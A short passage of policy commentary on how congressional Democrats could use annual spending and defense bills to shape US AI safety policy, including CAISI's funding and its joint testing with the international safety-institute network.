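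Democrats' best opportunities will be in laws the president needs, above all the yearly spending and defense acts. They could raise CAISI's budget and require it to rejoin the safety-institute network's joint tests, which it has not taken part in since early 2025. They could ask the State Department for any written understanding with China on AI incidents. They could also forbid the use of American funds to oppose the UN Global Dialogue. The administration would probably argue, as the Justice Department did over OSTP's meetings in 2011, that Congress may not direct diplomacy through the budget.
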